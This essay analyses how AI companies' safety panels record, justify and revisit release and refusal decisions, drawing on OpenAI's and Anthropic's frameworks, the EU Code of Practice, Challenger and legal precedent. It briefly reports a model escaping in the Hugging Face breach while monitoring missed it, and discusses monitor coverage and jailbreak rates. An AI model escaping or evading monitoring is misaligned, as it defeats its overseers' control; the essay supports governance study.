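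For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results in each tracked field, its reasoning and any other context that was decisive. It may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety, and it has not promised to mark where it does so.

The framework has no rule about recording dissent within SAG or the interests of its members. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does describe protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for the outside assessors the company began to host in November 2026. Asking SAG's members for similar disclosures and filing them with each verdict would take little extra work.

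OpenAI handled one part of the Astra record well. When it upgraded its provisional finding on the model's cyber ability, it linked to the earlier assessment and explained that it had since gathered more evidence, so readers could see both versions and what had changed.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. OpenAI asks whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, so it can approve a model without stating its benefits. A written judgment about benefits is easier to dispute because readers can ask whether a more limited release could have delivered the same benefits. Anthropic must also discuss whether certain decisions to deploy models internally between reports still appear reasonable given what it has since learned.

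Anthropic commits to disclosing every redaction in the public version of the report and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general. Its reasons for redacting include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and other regular staff receive a minimally redacted version. Before July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full text. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and to information that is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive.

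Two hundred readers are still a useful check, because they can compare the public version with the full one and object if an important passage is missing. But the check would be weak if most of them had helped write the report, and Anthropic has not specified in the policy how it chooses them.

Anthropic also circulates staff objections more widely. The company asks for internal feedback on the weaknesses and gaps in a draft report, sends it to the chief executive and the RSO with the report, and shares it with the Board and the LTBT after approval. It doesn't promise to publish any of the feedback. Staff may also use the feedback to improve the draft, which is sensible, but they should keep the original comments, because an author can respond to an objection by deleting the sentence that prompted it without fixing the underlying problem.

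Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each model. Someone looking for the reasons behind a particular launch may find only a system card, or the shorter analysis Anthropic publishes when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

### The justification that the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety and security chapter. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models.

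In that report, the company must justify its decision to proceed by explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. When one of the listed conditions occurs, the company must update the report. This requirement is similar to the "reopen if" entry in the Tern 3 record.

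The justification must also detail the safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that the tests missed, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that people get around. If Tern 3's makers had decided to tolerate a jailbreak rate of 5 percent, the measured 3 percent would leave a margin of two percentage points. They would have to explain why that was enough when their own staff had written the jailbreaks.

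The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. Companies must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can read examples that staff didn't pick. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the rules still require the company to submit its reasons for proceeding by the time it launches.

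The duty has gaps. A company could describe how it made the decision without mentioning that two reviewers objected. The company must list the topics on which the model should refuse, but its justification concerns only whether the risk is acceptable, so it need not discuss the harm of refusing honest users. A company that shelves a model before sale has no Model Report to submit. The AI Office will therefore see many more arguments for release than against it, making it harder to tell whether a company's standard is strict.

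The public gets much less information than the Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

OpenAI has adopted the duty to document a justification and the conditions that would undermine it, but its public wording on regular updates is a little looser than the Code's. Under the Code, a company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially changed". Its wording could therefore let it skip an update the Code requires if a model became more deceptive but no more capable. Other triggers, such as a serious incident, might still force an update, and OpenAI describes its public document as a summary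 of its EU framework, so the full version may be stricter.

### Agreeing on the verdict but not on the reasons

Panels often find it easier to agree on what to do than on why. The best-known example is the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974 to recommend rules for research on fetuses, children, prisoners and other groups. Its 11 members included doctors, lawyers, scientists and ethicists.

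Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the commission's staff, described the experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). By their account, members largely agreed about particular kinds of research but disagreed when they explained their votes by appealing to general principles. They concluded that people's moral confidence often rests more on cases than on principles, and they defended casuistry, the old practice of judging a new case by comparing it with clear ones.

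In a 2004 oral history for HHS, the US health department, Toulmin gave examples of how this worked. Commissioners could compare harder cases with the Tuskegee study, an undoubtedly wicked one in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Jean Piaget's research was at the other extreme. He had studied how children think largely by talking to them and watching them solve puzzles. After a young lawyer told a public hearing that any research on children was unacceptable, commissioners joked that they would have to find a way of "decriminalizing Piaget". They knew his research was acceptable, so a principle that forbade it had to be wrong or incomplete.

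The legal scholar Cass Sunstein saw the same habit in courts. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstract question, they move to a more specific one. Sunstein considered this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect. A release panel benefits in the same way, because a member who cares most about pandemics and one who cares most about power concentrating in a few companies can still agree that a filter is too weak.

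Leaving out the reasons causes problems later, when staff have to apply the verdict. Suppose three reviewers approve a model unanimously. The first thinks it is too weak to be dangerous, the second trusts the filter, and the third believes a rival already offers the same ability. If the panel had voted on each reason separately, each would have lost two to one. Then the rival withdraws its product and an update makes the model stronger, so the third and first reviewers' reasons no longer hold. The panel would now reject the model two to one, but staff couldn't tell that from a record that reads "approved unanimously".

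American courts face this problem when most judges on a panel agree on a result but no single reason has a majority. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that lower courts should then follow the narrowest ground among the judges who supported the result. Lower courts have struggled with the rule because one ground is not always narrower than another. The rule would not help with the three reviewers' reasons either, since none is narrower than the others.

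Toulmin came to see a drawback in the commission's work. Its *Belmont Report* set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. When Toulmin was asked how far the commissioners had agreed on applying them, he said they had been "too easily satisfied with the formulation of these basic ideas" and had not thought enough about how to balance one against another. Later committees had the principles but not the discussions that had made the commissioners confident about particular cases.

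To avoid this, a panel needs only the kind of narrow explanation Sunstein had in mind, such as "the filter stopped 97 percent of jailbreaks, and we would not have approved the model below 95", rather than a shared moral theory. If members can't agree on even that, the record should give each member's reason and the fact that would change their vote. In the example, this would take three sentences, and staff would know to call the panel back when the update arrived.

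Panel members can also agree on a mistaken judgment. Commissioners from similar professions, or reviewers from one company, may find the same verdict obvious because none of them is the person it harms. When a panel writes down its reasons, outsiders can dispute them instead of having to trust the members' instincts.

### Whether to publish dissents

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would not work in the cold, and wanted no launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later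 found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known the engineers still objected.

This is a strong argument for recording a dissent and sending it to the decision-makers in the dissenter's own words. It is a weaker argument for publishing the dissent, because the people who needed the warning were inside NASA and its contractor. Publication helps most when the decision-makers have read the dissent and ignored it, or when other companies face the same danger. Outsiders learned that some OpenAI employees worried about how well Astra could be monitored because those employees chose to speak publicly, where a less confident reviewer would have stayed silent.

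Publishing the reasons and the dissent is also more honest, because a company that announces only its conclusion lets customers believe that its experts agreed. Since 2007, US law has required the Food and Drug Administration to publish a summary review when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, noting disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. When it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, the documents showed that its own statisticians were not persuaded that the drug worked, and doctors could read those objections before prescribing it.

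The main worry is that people speak less freely when they expect an audience. The US Federal Reserve provides unusually good evidence. Its rate-setting committee had taped its meetings for years, but many members did not know until 1993 that staff kept lasting transcripts. The Fed then began to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the change. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the language of the transcripts by computer and found that members prepared better but also conformed more. Their measure of members' influence on the debate suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

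The chilling effect would probably be stronger at an AI company than at the Federal Reserve. Fed governors serve long terms and are hard to remove, while a safety reviewer may depend on a manager who wants the launch. Company lawyers also have a reason to discourage written dissents, which can become evidence in a lawsuit.

But the Fed published the whole conversation, and a panel can publish much less. On the day of a decision, the Fed names the members who voted against it, with a sentence on what they preferred, and publishes the transcript only later. A release panel could publish the vote and a short dissent at launch and keep the discussion private. Dissenters should choose whether to be named, although in a panel of five their managers will probably guess who they are. If a dissent describes a working jailbreak, the company should remove that passage and mark the gap, as Anthropic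 does in its Risk Reports.

Reviewers can also use published dissents to protect their reputations. A reviewer who objects to every release will look wise after the first accident. Requiring a probability with each dissent helps, because a reviewer who predicts an 80 percent chance of an accident for each of ten releases will lose credibility if all ten go without one.

### Reasons written to fit the decision

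Thiokol's managers wrote down their reasons for launching after they had changed their recommendation. The statement they faxed to NASA called the temperature data inconclusive and presented the judgment as an engineering assessment. The engineers who knew the seals best still opposed the launch, but someone who read only the fax would have thought the experts agreed.

People can overstate the case for a decision without meaning to mislead. In a 1999 study, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had students rate a series of arguments and then decide an invented lawsuit involving the same arguments. After reaching a verdict, students rated the arguments for the side they chose as stronger than they had before, and those against it as weaker. A panel that writes its record a week after the meeting will probably remember the evidence as more one-sided than it seemed at the time.

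When the reasons are written down matters more than how sincere their author is. The private judgments members make before a meeting should go into the file unedited. Someone outside the launch team should draft the findings before the company announces the verdict, so that writing them can still change the result. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that their reasons don't support the outcome once they are on paper. A panel that discovers this after the launch has a strong incentive to find other reasons for the same verdict.

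The EU Code is weak on this point. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office they have followed the Code, but they don't have to keep the information in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. A compilation made two years later, perhaps after an accident, is likely to make the decision look tidier than it was. Companies should at least keep the original dated documents and hand them over with the compilation.

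Dated records would also have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If SAG had recorded OpenAI's reading of the safeguards rule for an earlier model, the company could have published that entry and answered much of the Midas Project's complaint. If SAG first adopted that reading while reviewing GPT-5.3-Codex, the critics had good reason to be suspicious.

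## Keeping verdicts consistent from case to case

Even if SAG had recorded how it interpreted the safeguards rule for one model, it would still have had to decide whether to interpret the rule the same way for the next. If the first interpretation counted as a precedent, the panel would have to follow it or explain why it didn't. Without precedents, the model may write an exploit for one defender and refuse to write it for another, and staff have to train the model on contradictory verdicts. A launch team that knows the panel's verdicts are inconsistent can also delay a case until the members it prefers are on duty.

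Precedents matter most when panel members disagree with them. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who thought the core of a system of precedent was that judges must sometimes "follow decisions they do not agree with". A panel that follows only the verdicts it would have reached anyway is treating them as illustrations rather than as binding.

### Following, distinguishing and overruling

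Suppose a user without verified access pastes in a public notice about a flaw in server software and asks for an exploit. A panel rules that the model should decline and offer a patch and a version check, because many servers are still unpatched and the model can't tell defenders from attackers. Over the next year, three similar cases arrive.

In March, a user asks the model for an exploit of a flaw in office printers, saying it is for a class presentation. Offices rely on these printers, many are unpatched, and the model can't check the user's story. The panel follows the precedent and needs to write only one sentence in its record.

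In June a student asks for an exploit for a practice program that teachers publish with deliberate flaws for beginners to learn on. The student has no verified access, so the precedent literally covers the request. But nobody runs the program on a real server, so an attacker would gain nothing. The panel distinguishes the case, meaning it keeps the precedent, allows the request and writes down the difference that mattered. The precedent now clearly covers only software that people rely on.

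In December a user pastes in a notice much like the original one. The request is the same in every relevant way, but testers have found that free models write exploits for published flaws within minutes, and that refusals delay defenders' repairs by days. The panel concludes that refusing no longer protects many people. It overrules the precedent, and the model may now write exploits for flaws that already have a patch.

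Overruling a verdict takes the most work. Staff must retrain the model, change its tests and look for other verdicts that rest on the same reason. The printer verdict must also be overruled, but the practice-program verdict can stay because it already allowed the request. Users may keep getting the old answers for some time. When OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text, CNA reported.

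A panel can avoid this work by pretending that an irrelevant difference between two cases matters. In December it could have allowed the request because the first notice concerned a web server and the new one a mail server. It would not have had to admit that the earlier verdict was out of date, but staff would have trained the model to treat web servers and mail servers differently for no reason. Members should ask whether the difference they found has anything to do with the reason for the first verdict.

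Panels can choose how much weight to give a single precedent. Caputo mentions an approach from legal systems based on written codes, *jurisprudence constante*, in which one decision carries little weight but a long series of similar ones carries a lot. This approach may suit a new refusal panel well, because the panel's first verdict on an unfamiliar kind of request is partly a guess. The panel could treat that verdict as advice and make it binding after three or four similar cases have come out the same way.

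### Local precedents in research ethics committees

Research ethics committees can draw on decades of past verdicts. For *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), Laura Stark observed the meetings of three American university boards. She found that members judged unfamiliar proposals by comparing them with ones the board had already reviewed, which she called "local precedents". This helped each board stay consistent with its own past decisions, but two boards with different histories could compare the same proposal with different cases and reach different, reasonable verdicts.

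Research review boards can reach different decisions about the same study. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported submitting one observational study, which involved no experimental treatment, for review at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quicker expedited review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,700 hours on the approvals. In 2001 Henry Silverman and colleagues compared 16 boards' decisions on a trial of ventilator settings for patients with severe lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three let researchers enrol prisoners.

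Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards in 2011 and found this kind of variation repeatedly. They also found very little research on whether boards protect participants. Without that research, nobody can tell whether the clinic that rejected Green's study was too strict or the others were too lenient, although most people would probably guess that the clinic was too strict.

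Since January 2020, the United States has reduced this disagreement by requiring most federally funded studies that run at several American sites to use a single board. Researchers get one answer instead of 43, but a mistake by that board affects every site. An AI company with one central panel is in the same position, and a mistaken rule can reach every user on the same day.

Groups within such a company could still develop their own precedents. OpenAI's separate groups for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement will each remember their own past cases. If the biology group treats "cannot rule out" as a reason for safeguards and the self-improvement group treats it as a reason for another test, each can be consistent for years without noticing that they disagree. Precedents that aren't written down are also lost when the members who remember them leave.

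### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta created to rule on disputed posts, works under written rules about precedent. Its charter makes past decisions "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar. When Meta finds identical posts in a parallel context, it must consider whether it can feasibly apply the board's decision to them. The board publishes at most several dozen decisions a year and receives hundreds of thousands of appeals, so most users can benefit from its work only if Meta applies its decisions to other posts.

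Since 2023 the board has also issued short summary decisions that it marks as having no value as precedents. They cover cases where Meta admitted a mistake as soon as the board asked about it, and a small panel approves them without public comments. AI panels could mark verdicts they reach in a hurry the same way. Otherwise, a decision that three people rushed through the night before a launch may guide the company for a year.

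Meta has generally complied with the board's binding rulings on individual posts. It must respond publicly to the board's broader recommendations but may decline them. By the board's count in 2025, Meta had implemented or made progress on about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That figure is probably generous because it includes partial implementation and much of the information comes from Meta.

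In a 2023 case, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. Meta has therefore been most willing to obey on single posts, where obeying requires little change, and has kept control over the general rules. An AI panel with binding power over individual launches could have the same problem if executives can rewrite the framework it applies.

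### A noise audit

A company can measure how consistent its panels are by having two of them judge the same cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit, where "noise" means unwanted variation between verdicts on the same or equivalent cases. In *Noise* they describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters' quotes for the same customer to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent.

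Suppose a company takes 40 old refusal cases, removes the original verdicts and gives them to two panels that don't confer.

| | Panel B refuses | Panel B allows |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A refuses | 14 | 5 |
| Panel A allows | 5 | 16 |

The panels agree on 30 of 40 cases, or 75 percent, but some of that agreement is luck. Each panel refuses 19 cases (47.5 percent) and allows 21 (52.5 percent). If they decided at random at those rates, they would both refuse the same case 22.6 percent of the time (0.475 × 0.475) and both allow it 27.6 percent of the time (0.525 × 0.525), so they would agree on about 50 percent of cases.

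Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this chance component:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

Review panels can reach different verdicts on the same case. In 2006 Emma Angell and colleagues compared the verdicts of three English ethics committees on 18 applications. The committees agreed on 11, for a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

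The 75 percent figure can mislead without kappa. Two panels would also agree 75 percent of the time if both refused one case, both allowed 29, and each refused five of the remaining 10 that the other allowed. But each panel would be allowing 85 percent of the cases, so chance alone would produce about 74.5 percent agreement, and kappa would be only 0.02. If a company's model answers nearly everything, high agreement is likely by chance and isn't reassuring. Kappa is also imprecise with so few cases. For the original audit, its rough 95 percent range is 0.23 to 0.77.

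The pattern of the ten disagreements is more useful than either number. If Panel A refused all ten and Panel B allowed them, kappa would hardly change, at 0.53, but the company would know that A is stricter and could fix the difference by agreeing on one standard. If each panel refused five that the other allowed, the problem is harder to fix because the panels notice different things. They need to go through the cases together and find out whether somebody misread the request, the rule is unclear, or the members weigh two aims differently. If they weigh the aims differently, whoever has the authority should choose one answer and record it as a precedent.

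The audit can also include a few repeated cases, disguised by changing names and minor details, to check whether a panel gives the same verdict twice. If both panels allow a request that the company originally refused, the company's standard has probably shifted since the first verdict. At 20 minutes a case, each panel would need about 13 hours.

Release decisions are too rare to audit this way, since no company has 40 comparable launches. A company could instead invent cases by changing one feature of a real launch at a time. England's Health Research Authority runs a similar check by sending the same application to several ethics committees and comparing their minutes. In 2017, Samantha Trace and Simon Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises and a similar earlier one. On average, only 23 to 35 percent of the issues a committee raised were among the ones committees raised most often. Two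 release panels could likewise reach the same verdict for largely different reasons, and an audit that compares only verdicts would miss the difference.

### Turning cases into guidance

Panels settle a few dozen cases, so someone has to extend their precedents to the millions of other requests a model handles. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington proposed two methods for doing so.

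Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) described in *Case Repositories* how to build a collection of judged cases. They started with 33 questions about legal advice, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells users' data asked what its legal strategy should be. In six workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts their opinions depended on. For the game company, these facts included whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data.

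GPT-4 then rewrote each question to vary one of these facts. In one version the advertisers collected nothing, in another they collected data independently, and in a third they shared it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would judge five possible responses to each version: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer and a follow-up question. They would rate how appropriate each response was and how likely it was to harm the user or others.

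The proposal comes with a demonstration but no evidence that models behave better afterwards. Its most useful idea for a refusal panel is to vary one fact at a time. If a panel approves an exploit for a practice program and refuses one for a printer, staff can write versions in between, such as a printer discontinued ten years ago, to find where the verdict changes. The panel would then know how far its precedent extends before a user tests it. Public ratings are less suitable for dangerous biology, where people would need expertise to recognise a harmful answer.

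In *Case Law Grounding* (2025), Chen and Zhang tested a method they had first circulated in 2023. For each new case, software finds past cases with similar wording. A person or a language model then decides whether each past case applies as a precedent, much as a judge decides whether to follow or distinguish an earlier case. The decisions in the cases that apply determine the verdict.

Chen and Zhang tried the method on two tasks. In the first, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the second, 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5. For comparison, half of the design had people work from written guidelines instead. A verdict counted as accurate if it matched the community's actual moderation decision or the ratings of people from the same group.

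In four of the five groups, people who used precedents were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than people who used guidelines, and language models improved by 21 to 33 points. The fifth group was AmItheAsshole, a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Neither people nor models improved significantly there, perhaps because its moderators let most things through even when the rules were unclear.

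Precedents helped in those four groups only when they were binding. The people who marked the precedents also gave their own opinion of each case, which did not have to follow the precedents. These opinions were not significantly more accurate than the verdicts of people who had only guidelines. People seem to have been better at recognising a similar case than at deciding what to do about it. In AmItheAsshole, however, people's own opinions beat the guidelines by 20 points, while binding precedents did not.

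Chen and Zhang also looked at how many past cases people need to see. Accuracy levelled off after three to five cases in some groups and was still rising at ten in another. With very few cases, it was unpredictable. Sometimes none of the similar cases had the right answer, so no choice of precedents could have produced it. A refusal panel with only 20 past verdicts would often have this problem.

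The results may not carry over to refusals of dangerous requests. Accuracy in these experiments meant agreeing with a community's earlier decisions, which is a sensible aim for a forum about games. If a company's past refusals were too strict, the same method would repeat that strictness in new cases. Similar wording is also a poor guide when people lie, since an attacker's request for an exploit can read exactly like a defender's.

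Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) puts this research into a legal framework. Judges extend patterns from past cases to new ones, much as AI models do with their training data. When precedent supports several answers equally well, judges turn to principles and policy. Caputo therefore argues for using rules and cases together when training models. The comparison is limited because training data mixes good and bad answers without marking which ones the model must follow, so someone still has to choose the precedents. Caputo disclosed starting to collaborate with the Washington researchers after writing the essay.

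A later test suggests that clearer rules can fix some inconsistency. In 2025 Luxi He and colleagues had a group of AI models judge 5,000 real chatbot conversations against written principles. The models' verdicts became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles or told the models how to interpret them. This takes less work than collecting hundreds of judged cases, but it won't help when two clear principles conflict. For those conflicts a company needs examples of borderline cases, so thezvi's objection to the easy examples in OpenAI's new Model Spec is serious.

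### Anthropic's pause commitment

Companies can also avoid following their precedents by changing the rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was committed until February 2026 to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It replaced the policy that month.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet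 the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The company added that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. It preferred to restructure the policy openly before reaching those levels.

Anthropic has replaced the general commitment with a published roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. It still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead over its rivals. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model can make a strong case for safety. In that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay development until it can. Neither promise covers a situation where several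 companies are close together and some of them are careless. That seems the most likely situation, and it is the one in which the old promise would have burdened Anthropic the most.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. In a follow-up post, thezvi wrote that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. That is one person's memory of private conversations, but it fits what the policy said.

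The dispute was still going in October, when Nathan Calvin of Encode included the change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered by listing sacrifices it had made for safety, including its strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. These are good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices when it judges them worthwhile, but people relied on the old commitment because it was supposed to hold even when the company judged otherwise.

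Anthropic's first and third reasons are strong. A threshold is a bad trigger for a pause if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and a company will end up breaking a promise to do the impossible. The political reason is weaker, because a company's own commitment is meant to hold whatever governments do. Anthropic could also have kept the pause for the thresholds it knew how to test.

### Smaller changes in the same direction

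In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its own policy in several small ways, including finishing one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months because the company thought the short deadline was producing rushed tests. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse voluntarily. But because the company doubled the interval after missing the deadline, an outsider can't easily tell whether the new rule is better or just easier to meet.

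Anthropic clarified its threshold for automating AI research in April and changed it again in July. It added that a model would not cross the threshold if progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company wanted to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Its reasoning is sound up to a point, since AI may speed research up only enough to keep offsetting a slowdown in the ordinary sources of progress. But this change, like the one in April, probably makes the threshold harder to cross, and a company's models could be doing most of its research without meeting it.

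Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock market listing, so the wording of the framework's rules now has practical consequences.

Anthropic's procedure for changing the policy is a partial safeguard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the Board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. Readers can therefore find every change, but they can't see how it would have affected past verdicts. If Anthropic judged its last five models under both the old and new wording and published the ten results, readers would know whether the change only clarified the policy.

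### OpenAI's rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules, less than two weeks after finding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It said that models had become risky to train and test as well as to release, and that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. The Hugging Face breach supports this explanation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring system was not watching the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

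OpenAI strengthened some protections before it had a rewritten framework, and its stricter monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It also plans to involve outside organisations in its new approach. The Next Web complained that until the new framework appears, the 20 percent is the only number anyone can hold OpenAI to. The framework had not appeared by early December.

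Anthropic removed a commitment before any model had triggered it. This avoided the appearance of changing the rule for one launch, but it also meant nobody could find out whether the company would have kept its word. OpenAI announced its rewrite while a specific model, Astra, was waiting, and then rightly judged that model under the old framework. The risk is that OpenAI will write the new framework to match whatever it did with Astra.

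Courts can announce a new rule for future cases but decide the present case under the old one, a practice called prospective overruling. An AI company could do the same when the new rule is looser, and apply stricter rules immediately. A launch team would then gain nothing for the model under review by asking for a looser rule.

### Revisiting old decisions

A panel usually returns to a verdict only after something goes wrong. Anthropic has committed to reconsidering certain internal deployments on a schedule, with each Risk Report covering those since the last one. These deployments involve models whose risks of misalignment or of automating research significantly exceed those in an earlier report, including any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company must also explain how it made each decision.

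A reporting duty suits internal deployments because outsiders can't observe them and complain. The company must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report, so a decision that looked reasonable on paper can fail if staff never followed the plan.

In its report, Anthropic must discuss decisions to deploy a model but not decisions to hold one back, and it doesn't have to reverse any decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, so the people who made a decision will often approve the verdict on it. Reviewers who know how a decision turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable, so reviewers should read the original record and write down what they would have decided before they learn what happened.

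Refusal verdicts need a similar schedule. A panel could pick ten past refusals at random each quarter and ask whether it would decide them the same way today. Random selection matters because people mostly remember the cases that caused trouble.

### When consistency is the wrong aim

Consistent verdicts are valuable when cases are alike, but AI models reviewed six months apart often differ. Suppose a panel approved a model without biology filters in spring because it scored 40 percent on a test, below the 50 percent threshold for requiring them. If its successor scores 65 percent in autumn, requiring filters applies the same standard, even though the verdict changes. Approving the successor without filters because the panel had never required them before would depart from that standard.

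An outdated standard is harder to notice. The 50 percent threshold may have made sense when users had only a chatbot, but it may no longer suit users with agents that can search databases and run software for days. The panel would then have to overrule its own threshold even though the model's score hadn't changed.

Precedents that depend on evidence should therefore expire. The panel could list the facts behind each verdict, as the Tern 3 record does, and treat the verdict as advice after six months unless someone confirms the facts still hold. Precedents that rest on values can last much longer. A company doesn't need to reconsider twice a year whether its chatbot may flirt with children, and it should be wary of anyone who asks it to.

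Past verdicts can also lower a standard little by little. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the *Challenger* accident and called the process the "normalization of deviance". On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals, and the design did not allow for such damage. Each time the shuttle came back safely, and engineers and managers judged the damage to be an acceptable risk. That judgment then became a reason to accept the damage on later flights, even when it was worse. They were following precedent carefully, and each decision differed little from the one before.

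An AI panel could gradually lower its standard by approving a series of models, each with reasoning a little harder to monitor than the last. To prevent this, members should compare every new model with the original standard and state in writing that any exception they grant isn't a precedent.

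## Challenging a verdict from inside and outside

A company that rechecks its own verdicts tends to miss the mistakes its reviewers share, so other people need ways to object. These routes differ in who can use them and in what those people can see and change.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection in the panel | Members | The evidence before the panel | The verdict, before anyone acts on it |
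| Noncompliance report | Staff | Whatever their own work shows them | How the company applies its policy |
| Board review | Directors | Mostly what management sends them | Any verdict |
| External review | Outsiders the company agrees to admit | What their agreement allows | The company's argument and its reputation |
| Regulator or court | Officials, and people who claim harm | Documents and testimony they can demand | The company's conduct, through orders, penalties or damages |
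| User appeal | Someone the company has banned | Usually a short notice | One account |

### Objections from inside the company

An objection is most useful before anyone acts on the verdict. A member of SAG can argue in the meeting, but OpenAI's published rules don't give a member who loses the argument the right to take the case to leadership. A member who thinks leadership is too lenient has to go to the board, bypassing the executives who control reappointment.

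The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more formal process. An employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a safety question can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel of people who did not work on the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can propose one of its members. A senior manager then answers in writing, and the employee can appeal. An AI company could complete a similar process within days if it set a deadline.

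Anthropic has a channel for the narrower complaint that someone broke its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version adopted in July 2026, staff can complain anonymously or by name and choose who receives the complaint. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a Board member.

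Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the person who reported it. The Board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators rejected. If investigators confirm a breach that involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the Board promptly and may also tell the public.

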